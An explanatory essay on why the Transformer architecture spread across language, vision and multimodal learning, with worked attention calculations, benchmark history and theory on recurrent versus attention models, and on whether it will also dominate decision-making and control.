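# Why the Transformer became the common neural network for language, vision and multimodal learning, and whether it will do the same for decision-making

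## The architectures and the question

The Transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017 for translating text. It is now the usual starting point for language models, many image models, and models that take in several kinds of data at once. Before then, researchers used one kind of network for photographs and another for speech or text, and people who built game-playing programs and robots borrowed from both. Researchers still disagree about why the Transformer spread so far. They disagree more about whether it will also become the standard for decision-making, where a program has to choose actions to control a body or machine or to play a game.

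An architecture is the form of a model's calculation, with the values of its adjustable numbers, called parameters, left blank. Training sets the parameters by changing them little by little until the model's errors on a set of examples are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) compares this to curve fitting. Choosing to fit a straight line to a set of points means choosing an architecture with two parameters, while a cubic curve has four. A large network has billions, but the procedure is the same in principle.

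In many systems, a main network called the backbone turns raw input into an internal representation, and a smaller "head" turns that representation into the output for one task. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the dominant arrangement in computer vision. One backbone can serve a head that names the object in a photograph and another that draws a box around it. In a robot, the head might produce motor commands.

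Infinitely many curves pass through any handful of points, so the data alone cannot settle which curve to prefer. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some answers over others before it has seen any data, and a network's architecture is one source of it. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) explain that a bias that suits the problem reduces the number of examples a model needs, while an unsuitable one can prevent the model from learning the right answer. They add that when data and computing are cheap, a designer can reasonably choose a flexible network that needs more examples. Robot data is slow and somewhat expensive to collect, so the same reasoning could favour a stronger bias in robotics.

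### The families before the Transformer

*Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of Transformers in control, divides the Transformer's predecessors into a classical group and a deep learning group. The classical group contains linear models, Gaussian mixture models and support vector machines.

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. It can estimate a house price from floor area and age. It does badly on photographs because each pixel position has its own weight, so the model applies different weights to the same cat when the cat appears ten pixels further left.

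In its basic form, a support vector machine separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Only the training examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, lets the same method draw curved boundaries.

A Gaussian mixture model describes a dataset as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data. Given a new input, the model returns the probability that each cluster produced that input.

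The deep learning group begins with the multilayer perceptron. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinear function, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a linear model. Every input number can affect every output number, so the inductive bias is weak.

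A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, often three pixels by three, across an image and records how strongly the patch at each location matches. After two such layers, each output depends on a five-by-five patch, and deeper stacks cover more. Because the same weights apply everywhere, shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that a convolutional network is a multilayer perceptron with many of its weights tied together. It can therefore compute fewer functions than the perceptron, but most of the functions it can't compute are useless for images.

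A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its recurrent state, a memory of fixed size, and stores the result as the new state, h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}). In training, the error signal passes back through every step, and over many steps it tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with a separate memory cell and learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell and uses two gates, the reset gate and the update gate (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*).

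Two later families matter for the comparisons with the Transformer. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, are recurrent networks whose state update is linear in the old state: s_t = A·s_{t−1} + B·x_t. Linear updates can be grouped in any way, so a processor can work on many steps of a training sequence at once, which is not possible with an LSTM. Hybrid models combine different ways of using past context, typically recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

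### How a Transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the stack of layers but removed recurrence and convolution. The network takes its input as tokens, which are units such as a piece of a word, a square patch of an image, a sensor reading or an action. A lookup table or a small learned layer converts each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original model.

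Attention by itself ignores word order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of words. The model therefore adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, and they got nearly identical results when the model learned the vectors instead.

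Each attention layer then multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position. The key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value holds the information itself. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when they point the same way.) The layer divides each score by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values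 of all tokens stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The division by √d keeps the scores small enough for training to work well. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, the original setting, typical scores would be around 8 or −8, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token. A small change in the parameters would then barely change the output, so learning would stall. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the typical size of the scores to 1.

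### One attention step by hand

This example uses three tokens, "Anna", "waved" and "she", and vectors with two entries, so d = 2 and √d ≈ 1.414. The entries are invented; in a real model, the learned matrices would produce them. The query for "she" is (2, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 |
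| waved | (0, 2) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| she | (1, 0) | (5, 5) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 |

The exponentials add up to 22.03, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The new vector for "she" is 0.768 × (10, 0) + 0.045 × (0, 10) + 0.187 × (5, 5), or about (8.6, 1.4). Most of it comes from "Anna". Without the division by √2, "Anna" would have received a weight of 0.867 and the other two tokens less, so the scaling keeps the weights more even.

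Suppose that "waved" has the query (0, 1). Its dot products with the three keys are 1, 2 and 0. A model that learns to predict the next token must not use later tokens, or it could copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. "Waved" therefore draws only on "Anna" and itself, with weights 0.33 and 0.67, and its new vector is about (3.3, 6.7). Without the mask, 14 per cent of the weight would have gone to "she". In full attention, each token may draw on every earlier token, as here.

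### The rest of the layer, and what it costs

Averaging with a single set of weights loses detail, so the original model runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own learned matrices and works on vectors of 64 numbers, so the eight together take about as much computation as one full-width head. One head might connect a pronoun to a name while another connects a verb to its object.

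Attention moves information between tokens. A feed-forward layer, which is a small multilayer perceptron, then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and shrinks the vector back to 512. A residual connection around each of these two parts adds the part's input to its output, x + f(x), before a rescaling step. This lets a part that has learned nothing useful leave the vector almost unchanged, and it gives the error signal a short route back through a deep stack. The original model stacks six layers in an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and six in a decoder, which writes the translation. Later models often keep only one of the two. A final softmax turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token.

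A trained model writes text one token at a time. Because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, the program can store these and compute only those of the newest token. The Transformer can therefore consult an exact record of what came before, but the record grows with every token. In a six-layer decoder of the original width, it takes 6,144 numbers per token (512 for keys and 512 for values in each layer). A six-layer LSTM of the same width keeps 6,144 numbers in total, however long the text.

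Attention compares every token with every other. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that the work in an attention layer therefore grows as n²·d, for n tokens and vectors of length d, while the work in a recurrent layer grows as n·d². The ratio is n/d, so with d = 512, attention takes about a tenth as much work as a recurrent layer on a 50-token sentence and about a hundred times as much on a 50,000-token document. But attention links any two tokens in a single step, where a recurrent network needs as many steps as the distance between them, and a processor can update all the tokens of a training text at the same time.

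### Decision-making as a learning problem

The usual mathematical description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action in the current state, and a reward for each step. The "Markov" part is the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. A policy is the function that maps what the agent, the program that acts, has observed to its next action; a chess program's policy maps a position to a move. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

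G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A value function estimates the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent can therefore correct its estimates after every step instead of waiting for the game to end. Many systems train one network as the policy and another as the value function, and the best architecture for one may not be the best for the other.

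Duarte and colleagues note that, under the Markov assumption, the best policy depends only on the current state if that state is fully visible. This matters for the Transformer because memory then adds nothing in principle, and a long memory is much of what attention provides. Memory can help under partial observability, when the current observation does not reveal everything needed to act well. For example, Wen and colleagues point out that a single camera image does not show a self-driving car how fast the other cars are moving. A recurrent policy carries a fixed-size state from step to step, while a Transformer policy takes the earlier observations themselves as input, up to some maximum length.

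Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. A chess player may lose on move 40 because of a mistake on move 12. Standard methods give recent actions more of the credit or blame. Wen and colleagues argue that attention can instead learn which past actions mattered. But remembering an event and recognising it as the cause of a reward are different abilities, and an architecture could improve one without the other.

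Reinforcement learning, or learning to act from rewards, can be online or offline. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own trial and error, so its data change whenever its policy changes. Early on, when it acts almost at random, it may rarely see a reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, which suits tasks where experimenting is dangerous or expensive. Imitation learning is simpler, because it copies the actions in recorded demonstrations and needs no rewards. Offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning are much like training a language model, with a record of observations, actions and sometimes rewards in place of a text, and the next action in place of the next word. But unlike a language model's errors on a test set, an agent's errors change what it sees next, so a wrong turn can put a robot somewhere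 its training data may never have covered.

Vision-language-action models, now a common form of robot policy, take this similarity furthest. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text and extend it to output robot actions.

### The candidate explanations

Wen and colleagues describe the Transformer's spread through language, vision and multimodal data as a "big convergence" of backbones. They then ask whether a design made for prediction also suits sequential decision-making, a field that has long struggled with credit assignment, partial observability and the need for huge amounts of experience. They are hopeful, but they consider any architecture worth trying as a backbone for large decision models if it meets three requirements: it should handle many tasks, activate only part of its parameters for each input, and accept several kinds of data. None of these obviously requires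 an attention mechanism. They also observe that most reinforcement learning work has used the Transformer unchanged from language and vision.

Wen and colleagues give five reasons for the Transformer's rise, one of which is the scaling law. As a Transformer grows, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve, roughly L(N) = α·(N/N₀)^−β + L∞, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the error that noise in the data makes unavoidable, and α, β and N₀ are constants. A developer can therefore estimate what a larger model will achieve before paying for it. Other architectures may follow such curves too, so the argument needs their curves for comparison. Wen and colleagues also report that studies of large decision models have found differing scaling patterns.

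Their second reason is throughput, the amount of data a model can process in a given time. An LSTM must process a sequence one step at a time, while a Transformer can process all the steps in parallel during training. This is a strong argument for choosing a Transformer over an LSTM, but a weaker one for choosing it over a state space model. It is weaker still for an agent that learns online, because the agent must wait for its environment to respond before taking its next step.

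The third is long-range interaction. A recurrent network gradually loses information from early in a sequence as it overwrites its state, but attention can retrieve that information directly. How useful this is in control depends on how much of the past a task requires, and for some tasks the last few observations are enough.

Fourth, Transformers train more stably. In recurrent networks, error signals can vanish or explode during training. Transformers tolerate a range of design settings without much loss in performance, which matters when a training run is too expensive to repeat. Wen and colleagues cite measurements of this tolerance from language models trained on fixed datasets. An agent that learns by trial and error trains on data that keep shifting, so the finding may not carry over.

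The last of the five is an efficient inductive bias. They cite theoretical work suggesting that attention layers favour functions that depend on only a few of the many inputs. This seems plausible for language, where a few earlier words often determine the next one. It is much less clear whether it also holds for keeping a walking robot balanced.

Two rival explanations give the architecture itself less credit. The first is that hardware and investment favoured the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention over an alternative of similar theoretical complexity because fast matrix-multiplication code already existed, and the software and money that followed may have widened the lead. If so, a different design with the same support might have done as well. The second explanation is convenience. Once words, image patches and actions are all tokens, the same code and engineering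 skills serve every field, and a team can join a language model to a vision model without inventing a new kind of network. Roboticists could adopt the Transformer for this convenience even if it had no advantage as a controller.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what an architecture can compute at a given size, but it is much less able to predict what the architecture will learn in training. As Duarte and colleagues recount, a perceptron with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough, but this did not make the multilayer perceptron the standard backbone for images or text. Proofs of what an architecture cannot compute are more useful, because no amount of training can overcome those limits.

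Scaling measurements show how quickly a design improves with more parameters, data or computation. They help researchers choose between two architectures only when someone has measured both under the same conditions, and they become less reliable beyond the sizes tested.

A matched comparison changes the architecture and holds data, computing and tuning effort as equal as possible. It is the most direct test of whether the architecture itself matters, but tuning is hard to equalize because researchers usually know one design better than the other and may have inherited settings that suit it. Released models are poorly suited to such tests. Goldblum and colleagues name architecture, training method and training data as the main influences on a pretrained backbone's performance. They acknowledge that the models available to them differed in all three and in how much tuning they had received,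 so an exact like-for-like comparison was impossible.

Released models show what developers chose when their own money was at stake, at sizes that few academic experiments reach. Those choices reflect the merits of a design, but also habit, available software and the chips already in the data centre. A team with working Transformer code and a deadline has good reason to keep it even if another design would do slightly better, so a long run of Transformer releases is weaker evidence than it seems. The evidence is stronger when a team does the work of switching to another design and then stays with it.

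## How one architecture replaced another

The standard models for speech recognition, image classification and machine translation each changed at least once between about 2010 and 2017. Researchers in each field reported scores on a shared test, so the order of events is easy to follow. The causes are harder to establish because the winning teams usually changed their data, hardware and training methods along with the network.

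### Speech

A typical speech recogniser of 2010 combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a chain of hidden states, each a fragment of a speech sound, with a probability for each move from one state to the next. A Gaussian mixture model estimated how likely each state was to produce a given slice of audio. Around 2012, deep networks replaced the Gaussian mixture model. They estimated the probability of each state from the audio, while the hidden Markov model still linked the states into words.

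According to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), researchers had first used neural networks in acoustic models more than 20 years earlier, but slow computers and small datasets limited the work, and Gaussian mixtures became the standard.

The usual test was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations. The score is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that Cambridge University reached 19.3 per cent in 2000 with a carefully engineered system. By 2015, several groups were easily getting 12 to 14 per cent from much simpler systems built on deep networks, and IBM had reached 8.0 per cent, partly by training larger models on more data. Human listeners have an error rate of about 4 per cent. Computers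 also became faster between 2000 and 2015, so deep networks don't account for all of the improvement.

A narrower experiment in *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) isolates the effect of depth. On Switchboard, a network with seven layers of about 2,000 units each had an error rate of 17.1 per cent, while a single-layer network of about 16,000 units, trained under the same conditions, had 22.1 per cent.

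No single design took over speech after that. IBM's next record, an error rate of 6.6 per cent, came from a mixture of recurrent and convolutional networks. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) raises the question of whether the field still needed speech experts, now that anyone could train a network on audio and transcripts. The record system in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) combined LSTMs with a convolutional design that had worked well on photographs.

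### Images

That design came out of an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million of them to sort new images into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image and made an error only if all five were wrong (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple.

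The leading early entries summarised each image with hand-designed measurements of edges and textures and passed these to a support vector machine. The winning error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and 25.8 per cent in 2011. Nobody entered a deep network in either year. In 2012 one team entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, and won with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

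Every team in the contest had the same training images, so data can't explain why AlexNet beat the runner-up. But the teams differed in computing power and training methods. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with 60 million parameters, a fast implementation on graphics processors (GPUs), and a new method to stop the network from memorising its training images. Convolutional networks had existed for years, and most vision researchers had given up on them. Data probably helps explain why they succeeded when they did, since a network the size of AlexNet needs a great many examples. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) lists large labelled datasets and GPUs among the three main reasons for the success of convolutional networks.

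Later winners kept convolution and made the networks deeper. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used residual connections to train networks of up to 152 layers, called ResNets. The Transformer's residual connections come from this work. A group of ResNets won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person. The winning error fell to 2.25 per cent in 2017, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

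### Translation before the Transformer

Attention came from machine translation. Around 2014, the standard translation program was phrase-based, meaning that it assembled sentences from a table of translated phrases, using many small components that engineers tuned separately. The usual score for translation quality, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

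*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) replaced all of this with two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, read the English sentence and compressed it into 8,000 numbers, and the second, the decoder, wrote the French sentence from those numbers. Each model took about ten days to train on eight GPUs. One model scored 30.6, below the 33.3 of a phrase-based baseline, and five averaged together scored 34.8. The best phrase-based system in that year's competition still scored higher, at 37.0.

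A headline score can reveal little about an architecture. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the order of the English input words, which put the first English words close to the first French ones, a single model's translation score rose from 25.9 to 30.6 with no change to the network. The Transformer later beat the best single rival on the same language pair by 1.2 points.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that squeezing a whole sentence into one fixed-size vector was the bottleneck. Their encoder kept a separate vector h_j for every source word, built by one recurrent network reading forwards and another reading backwards. Before writing output word i, a small network scored each h_j against the decoder's current state. Softmax turned the scores into weights α_ij, and the decoder received the weighted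 average

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

This is attention, three years before the Transformer. The decoder's state is the query, and h_j is both key and value. When translating "European Economic Area" into French, the model attended to "Area" as it wrote "zone", then moved back through the English words one at a time to finish the phrase.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained the network with and without attention on the same data by the same procedure. It scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the network with attention scored 21.50, higher than the network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

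This is one of the cleaner experiments in the record, but its plain network was small, with 1,000 units in the encoder and 1,000 in the decoder. The single LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues, which had a larger vocabulary and much more room to store a sentence, scored 30.6 BLEU without attention. Bahdanau and colleagues' model, which used attention, reached 28.45 after longer training. It beat the phrase-based system only on sentences without rare words, by 36.15 to 35.63.

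Results for English to German were similar. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), attention raised a recurrent model's score by 2.8 points, and further refinements brought it to 19.0, still below the phrase-based winner's 20.7. Within about a year, though, recurrent networks with attention had become the standard, and Google, Baidu and Systran were using them in large translation services.

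### The Transformer's first results

The table gives the scores that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 for two sizes of the Transformer and its strongest single-model rivals. They estimated training computation by multiplying training time, the number of GPUs and the speed of each GPU.

| Model | Type | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Operations to train, German | Operations to train, French |
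|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google) | LSTM with attention | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (Facebook) | convolution with attention | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE (Google) | LSTM with specialised sub-networks | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | attention only | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | attention only | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

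The base model trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and the big one for three and a half days. On translation into German, the base model beat every earlier system, including groups of models averaged together. It used about a third as much computation as the earlier system in the table that used the least.

The French results are more mixed. The base model scored lower than all three rivals, though each had used at least 36 times as much computation. Vaswani and colleagues give the big model's score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. Both scores beat the best single rival, but only 41.8 beats the best group of averaged models, which scored 41.29.

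"Attention Is All You Need" also changed one part of the base model at a time and scored each version on a separate German test, where the full model got 25.8. With one attention head instead of eight, it got 24.9. Without dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training so that it can't rely on any one of them, it got 24.6. Without label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for words other than the correct one, it got 25.3. Recurrent networks can also be trained with dropout and label smoothing, so some of the Transformer's lead could have come from better training.

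### Giving the old architecture the new training methods

Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tested this a year later at Google. Two of the Transformer's inventors, Niki Parmar and Llion Jones, were on the team, so the Transformer is unlikely to have been poorly tuned. The team started from GNMT, the recurrent model in the table, and rebuilt its encoder. They also added techniques that had arrived with the Transformer: several attention heads, label smoothing, layer normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside each layer) and synchronous training, in which all the GPUs combine their corrections before each update.

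The improved recurrent model, RNMT+, scored 41.00 on French and 28.49 on German, against 40.73 and 27.94 for the big Transformer and 38.95 and 24.67 for the original GNMT. A recurrent network with modern training therefore caught up with the Transformer. Its lead is small, and the error margins reflect variation within one training run, so the safest reading is a tie.

Chen and colleagues then removed the techniques one by one. Without layer normalisation, neither model trained stably. Without multiple heads, the Transformer lost 0.9 points and RNMT+ lost 0.6. Removing synchronous training lowered RNMT+'s score by 1.3 points and made the Transformer unstable.

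RNMT+ and the big Transformer tied in translation quality, but the Transformer needed about half the GPU time to learn to translate into French. Both took about 120 hours, RNMT+ on 32 GPUs and the Transformer on 16. On each GPU, RNMT+ processed 30 sentence pairs per second and the Transformer processed 50. The two models had almost the same number of parameters, and RNMT+ needed slightly fewer operations per pair, so the Transformer's advantage at this size came from keeping the hardware busier.

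The best models combined Transformer and recurrent layers. A Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12 on French, while the reverse arrangement scored 39.92. An encoder that stacked Transformer layers on top of recurrent ones reached 41.67. Attention seemed to be better for encoding a complete sentence, and recurrence for generating one word at a time. An agent choosing actions is in some ways more like the decoder, since it also works step by step from its own past outputs. But this was one experiment on translation, and every recurrent decoder in it also used attention over the source sentence.

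The switch to the Transformer continued despite RNMT+. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes an industry benchmark suite that measures how fast hardware trains standard models. The suite included a Transformer and one recurrent translator, GNMT, which its designers noted was less accurate than the Transformer. Researchers were also benefiting from the Transformer's speed advantage. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a big Transformer reached 29.3 on German after 85 minutes of training on 16 machines.

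### The spread beyond translation

The next change was pretraining. A developer first trains a model to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge quantity of ordinary text, which needs no human labels, and then adapts it to a particular task with far fewer examples. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT did this with Transformers in 2018, but the earlier ELMo, by Peters and colleagues, had already shown large gains from pretraining with LSTMs. Princeton lecture notes from that autumn list attention and pretraining as separate advances. After BERT, almost every comparison between old and new language systems mixed the effects of attention and pretraining.

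Code for the Transformer also became easier to read. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, told Stanford's CS224U podcast (2022) that the original code was closely tied to Google's own infrastructure and hard to read. Rush rewrote the model, with explanations, in PyTorch, a new and much easier programming library, and this version became a standard way to learn the design. A rival architecture would have needed similar work before many people could try it.

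In 2020, researchers at Google applied the Transformer to images by cutting each picture into square patches and treating the patches as tokens. According to Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, from March 2022, their Vision Transformer trained on enormous datasets and classified more than 90 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. That figure allows one guess per picture, so it isn't comparable with the five-guess error rates of the old contest. By early 2022 an updated version ranked second on ImageNet, behind a model that combined convolution with attention, and the best purely convolutional network barely made the top ten. The leading models differed in training data as well as architecture, so the ranking doesn't show how much architecture contributed.

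The change was slower in speech. *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speech Processing* (2020) covers Transformers, but still describes the combination of a deep network and a hidden Markov model as popular and efficient. In biology, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made headlines by quickly predicting protein shapes that had often taken biologists years to work out. It relied heavily on attention, but its designers added components specific to protein geometry and trained it on large databases of known structures and related sequences.

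Some models that join images to text also combined Transformers with convolutional networks. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned to match pictures with their captions from 400 million pairs collected from the internet. It used a Transformer for text, and OpenAI trained some versions with a convolutional ResNet for images and others with a Vision Transformer. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) used new attention layers to connect a pretrained language Transformer to a pretrained convolutional image network.

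Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2022) list GPT, BERT, AlphaFold 2 and CLIP as Transformer models, and advise students who want publications and have very big computers to consider training giant Transformers. If many researchers followed advice like this, the Transformer's list of successes would have grown even if other designs were just as good, because fewer people would have tested those designs at scale.

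All of these fields also had very large amounts of recorded data when the Transformer arrived. Robotics had nothing comparable, so even if the Transformer had succeeded in every other field, that would be weak evidence that it will succeed at control.

### What people expected

In the Quanta article, Neil Houlsby, one of the Vision Transformer's creators, thought it quite likely that Transformers or their derivatives would replace convolutional networks in the medium term. Atlas Wang of the University of Texas saw the appeal of a universal model, but pointed out that many of the new image models still used convolutions, and warned against assuming that the Transformer was the final design. Another possible obstacle was that a Transformer needed more computation in pretraining before it could outperform competing models, though Maithra Raghu of Google Brain thought that filters and other tools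 could overcome this. Houlsby was right that Transformers would become a standard choice for images, but his forecast would have been hard to get wrong because it also counted models that merely add attention to an existing design.

Rush made a more precise prediction, betting Jonathan Frankle of Harvard that another architecture would displace the Transformer in language processing by 1 January 2027. Rush made the bet partly because of S4, an early state space model. A few months later, in October 2022, Rush already expected to lose, but in a 2023 talk, *Do we need Attention?*, Rush still called it an open question whether attention was central to the success of pretraining.

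With less than a month to go, Rush looks likely to lose the bet. In October 2025, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues still described the Transformer as dominant in *The End of Transformers?*, though they asked whether that might soon change. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 19 forecasters put a 98 per cent probability on Transformers still leading most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. It may be harder to decide what counts as a Transformer, now that some language models mix attention with recurrent layers.

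Rush expected to lose the bet for practical reasons that had little to do with the merits of attention. Teams must commit to a design, computers and supporting software years before they train a very large model, so they avoid risky changes. Chip makers then build hardware around the design that already works, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

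## What theory says attention can and cannot compute

Habit and hardware explain part of the Transformer's spread, but attention also has provable strengths and weaknesses. Most of the proofs compare it with recurrent networks on two tasks that an agent with a memory may face. Attention is very good at the first, looking up something from the past, and much weaker at the second, keeping track of something that keeps changing.

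### The path from an error back to its cause

Training a recurrent network requires computing how the state at step k affected an error at a later step t. The gradient that measures this effect is a product with one factor for every step in between. Suppose the state is a single number that the network multiplies by w at each step. Over 100 steps the product is w¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.00003 for w = 0.9 and about 13,800 for w = 1.1. In the first case the gradient has vanished and the network learns almost nothing about step k, while in the second it has exploded and one update can ruin the parameters.

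*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended this calculation to states with many numbers, where a matrix replaces w. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches vectors that point in one of its special directions. In a linear network, gradients vanish over long spans if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 in size, and they can explode only if it is above 1. To limit exploding gradients, the paper proposed clipping, which scales an oversized gradient down to a set limit. Scaling up a vanished gradient doesn't help in the same way, because it enlarges the contributions of recent steps just as much.

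The LSTM's memory cell was an earlier remedy for vanishing gradients. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the cell feeds into itself with a fixed weight of 1, so this weight does not shrink the gradient even over a hundred steps. The remedy is only partial, however, because the gate that discards old content multiplies the gradient by a factor below 1.

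Attention avoids the long product because it links the two tokens directly, and the error signal returns along the same link. In the six-layer decoder of the original Transformer, the signal passes through at most six layers of attention over earlier output tokens, whether the two tokens are five positions apart or 5,000. The signal can still be weak, because each link multiplies it by an attention weight, and the weights over 5,000 tokens add up to only 1. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a longer context can weaken recall because more tokens compete for attention.

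The gradient argument is also weaker against newer recurrent networks than against the LSTM. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, point out that linear recurrent networks can avoid both vanishing and exploding gradients if training starts from well-chosen decay factors. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process under partial observability.)

### What a fixed-size state can hold

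Better training can't remove the limit on storage. Suppose a recurrent state holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. The network must read and then repeat 10,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so the passage carries about 166,000 bits. After the last token, the network's output depends only on its state, so two passages that lead to the same state produce the same output. The network can therefore copy at most 2^65,536 of the roughly 2^166,096 possible passages correctly. Even with perfect packing, the state could hold only about 3,900 tokens.

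Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general rule. If a state can take |S| different values, and the passage has L random tokens from a vocabulary of size D, then

probability of error > 1 − |S| / D^L

A state that is more than one bit too small already fails more than half the time.

A Transformer doesn't have to compress the passage, because it stores keys and values for every token. At 16 bits a number, those of the original decoder take up 98,304 bits per token, more than the recurrent network in the example keeps for the whole passage. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that two layers are enough for copying. Their construction takes the last n tokens it has written, finds the same n tokens in the original passage, and writes the token that came next. It goes wrong only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the passage. For 300 random letters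 and n = 5, the chance of a repeat is below 300² / 26⁵, or about 0.8 per cent.

They then trained networks to copy strings of random letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task on strings of up to 300 letters, and an LSTM didn't learn it at all. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on slightly longer ones, while a Transformer with a suitable way of marking position stayed almost perfect on strings of up to 1,000. The Transformer's accuracy started to drop when the researchers put repeated sequences of five or more letters in the strings, which suggests it had learned something close to the method in the proof.

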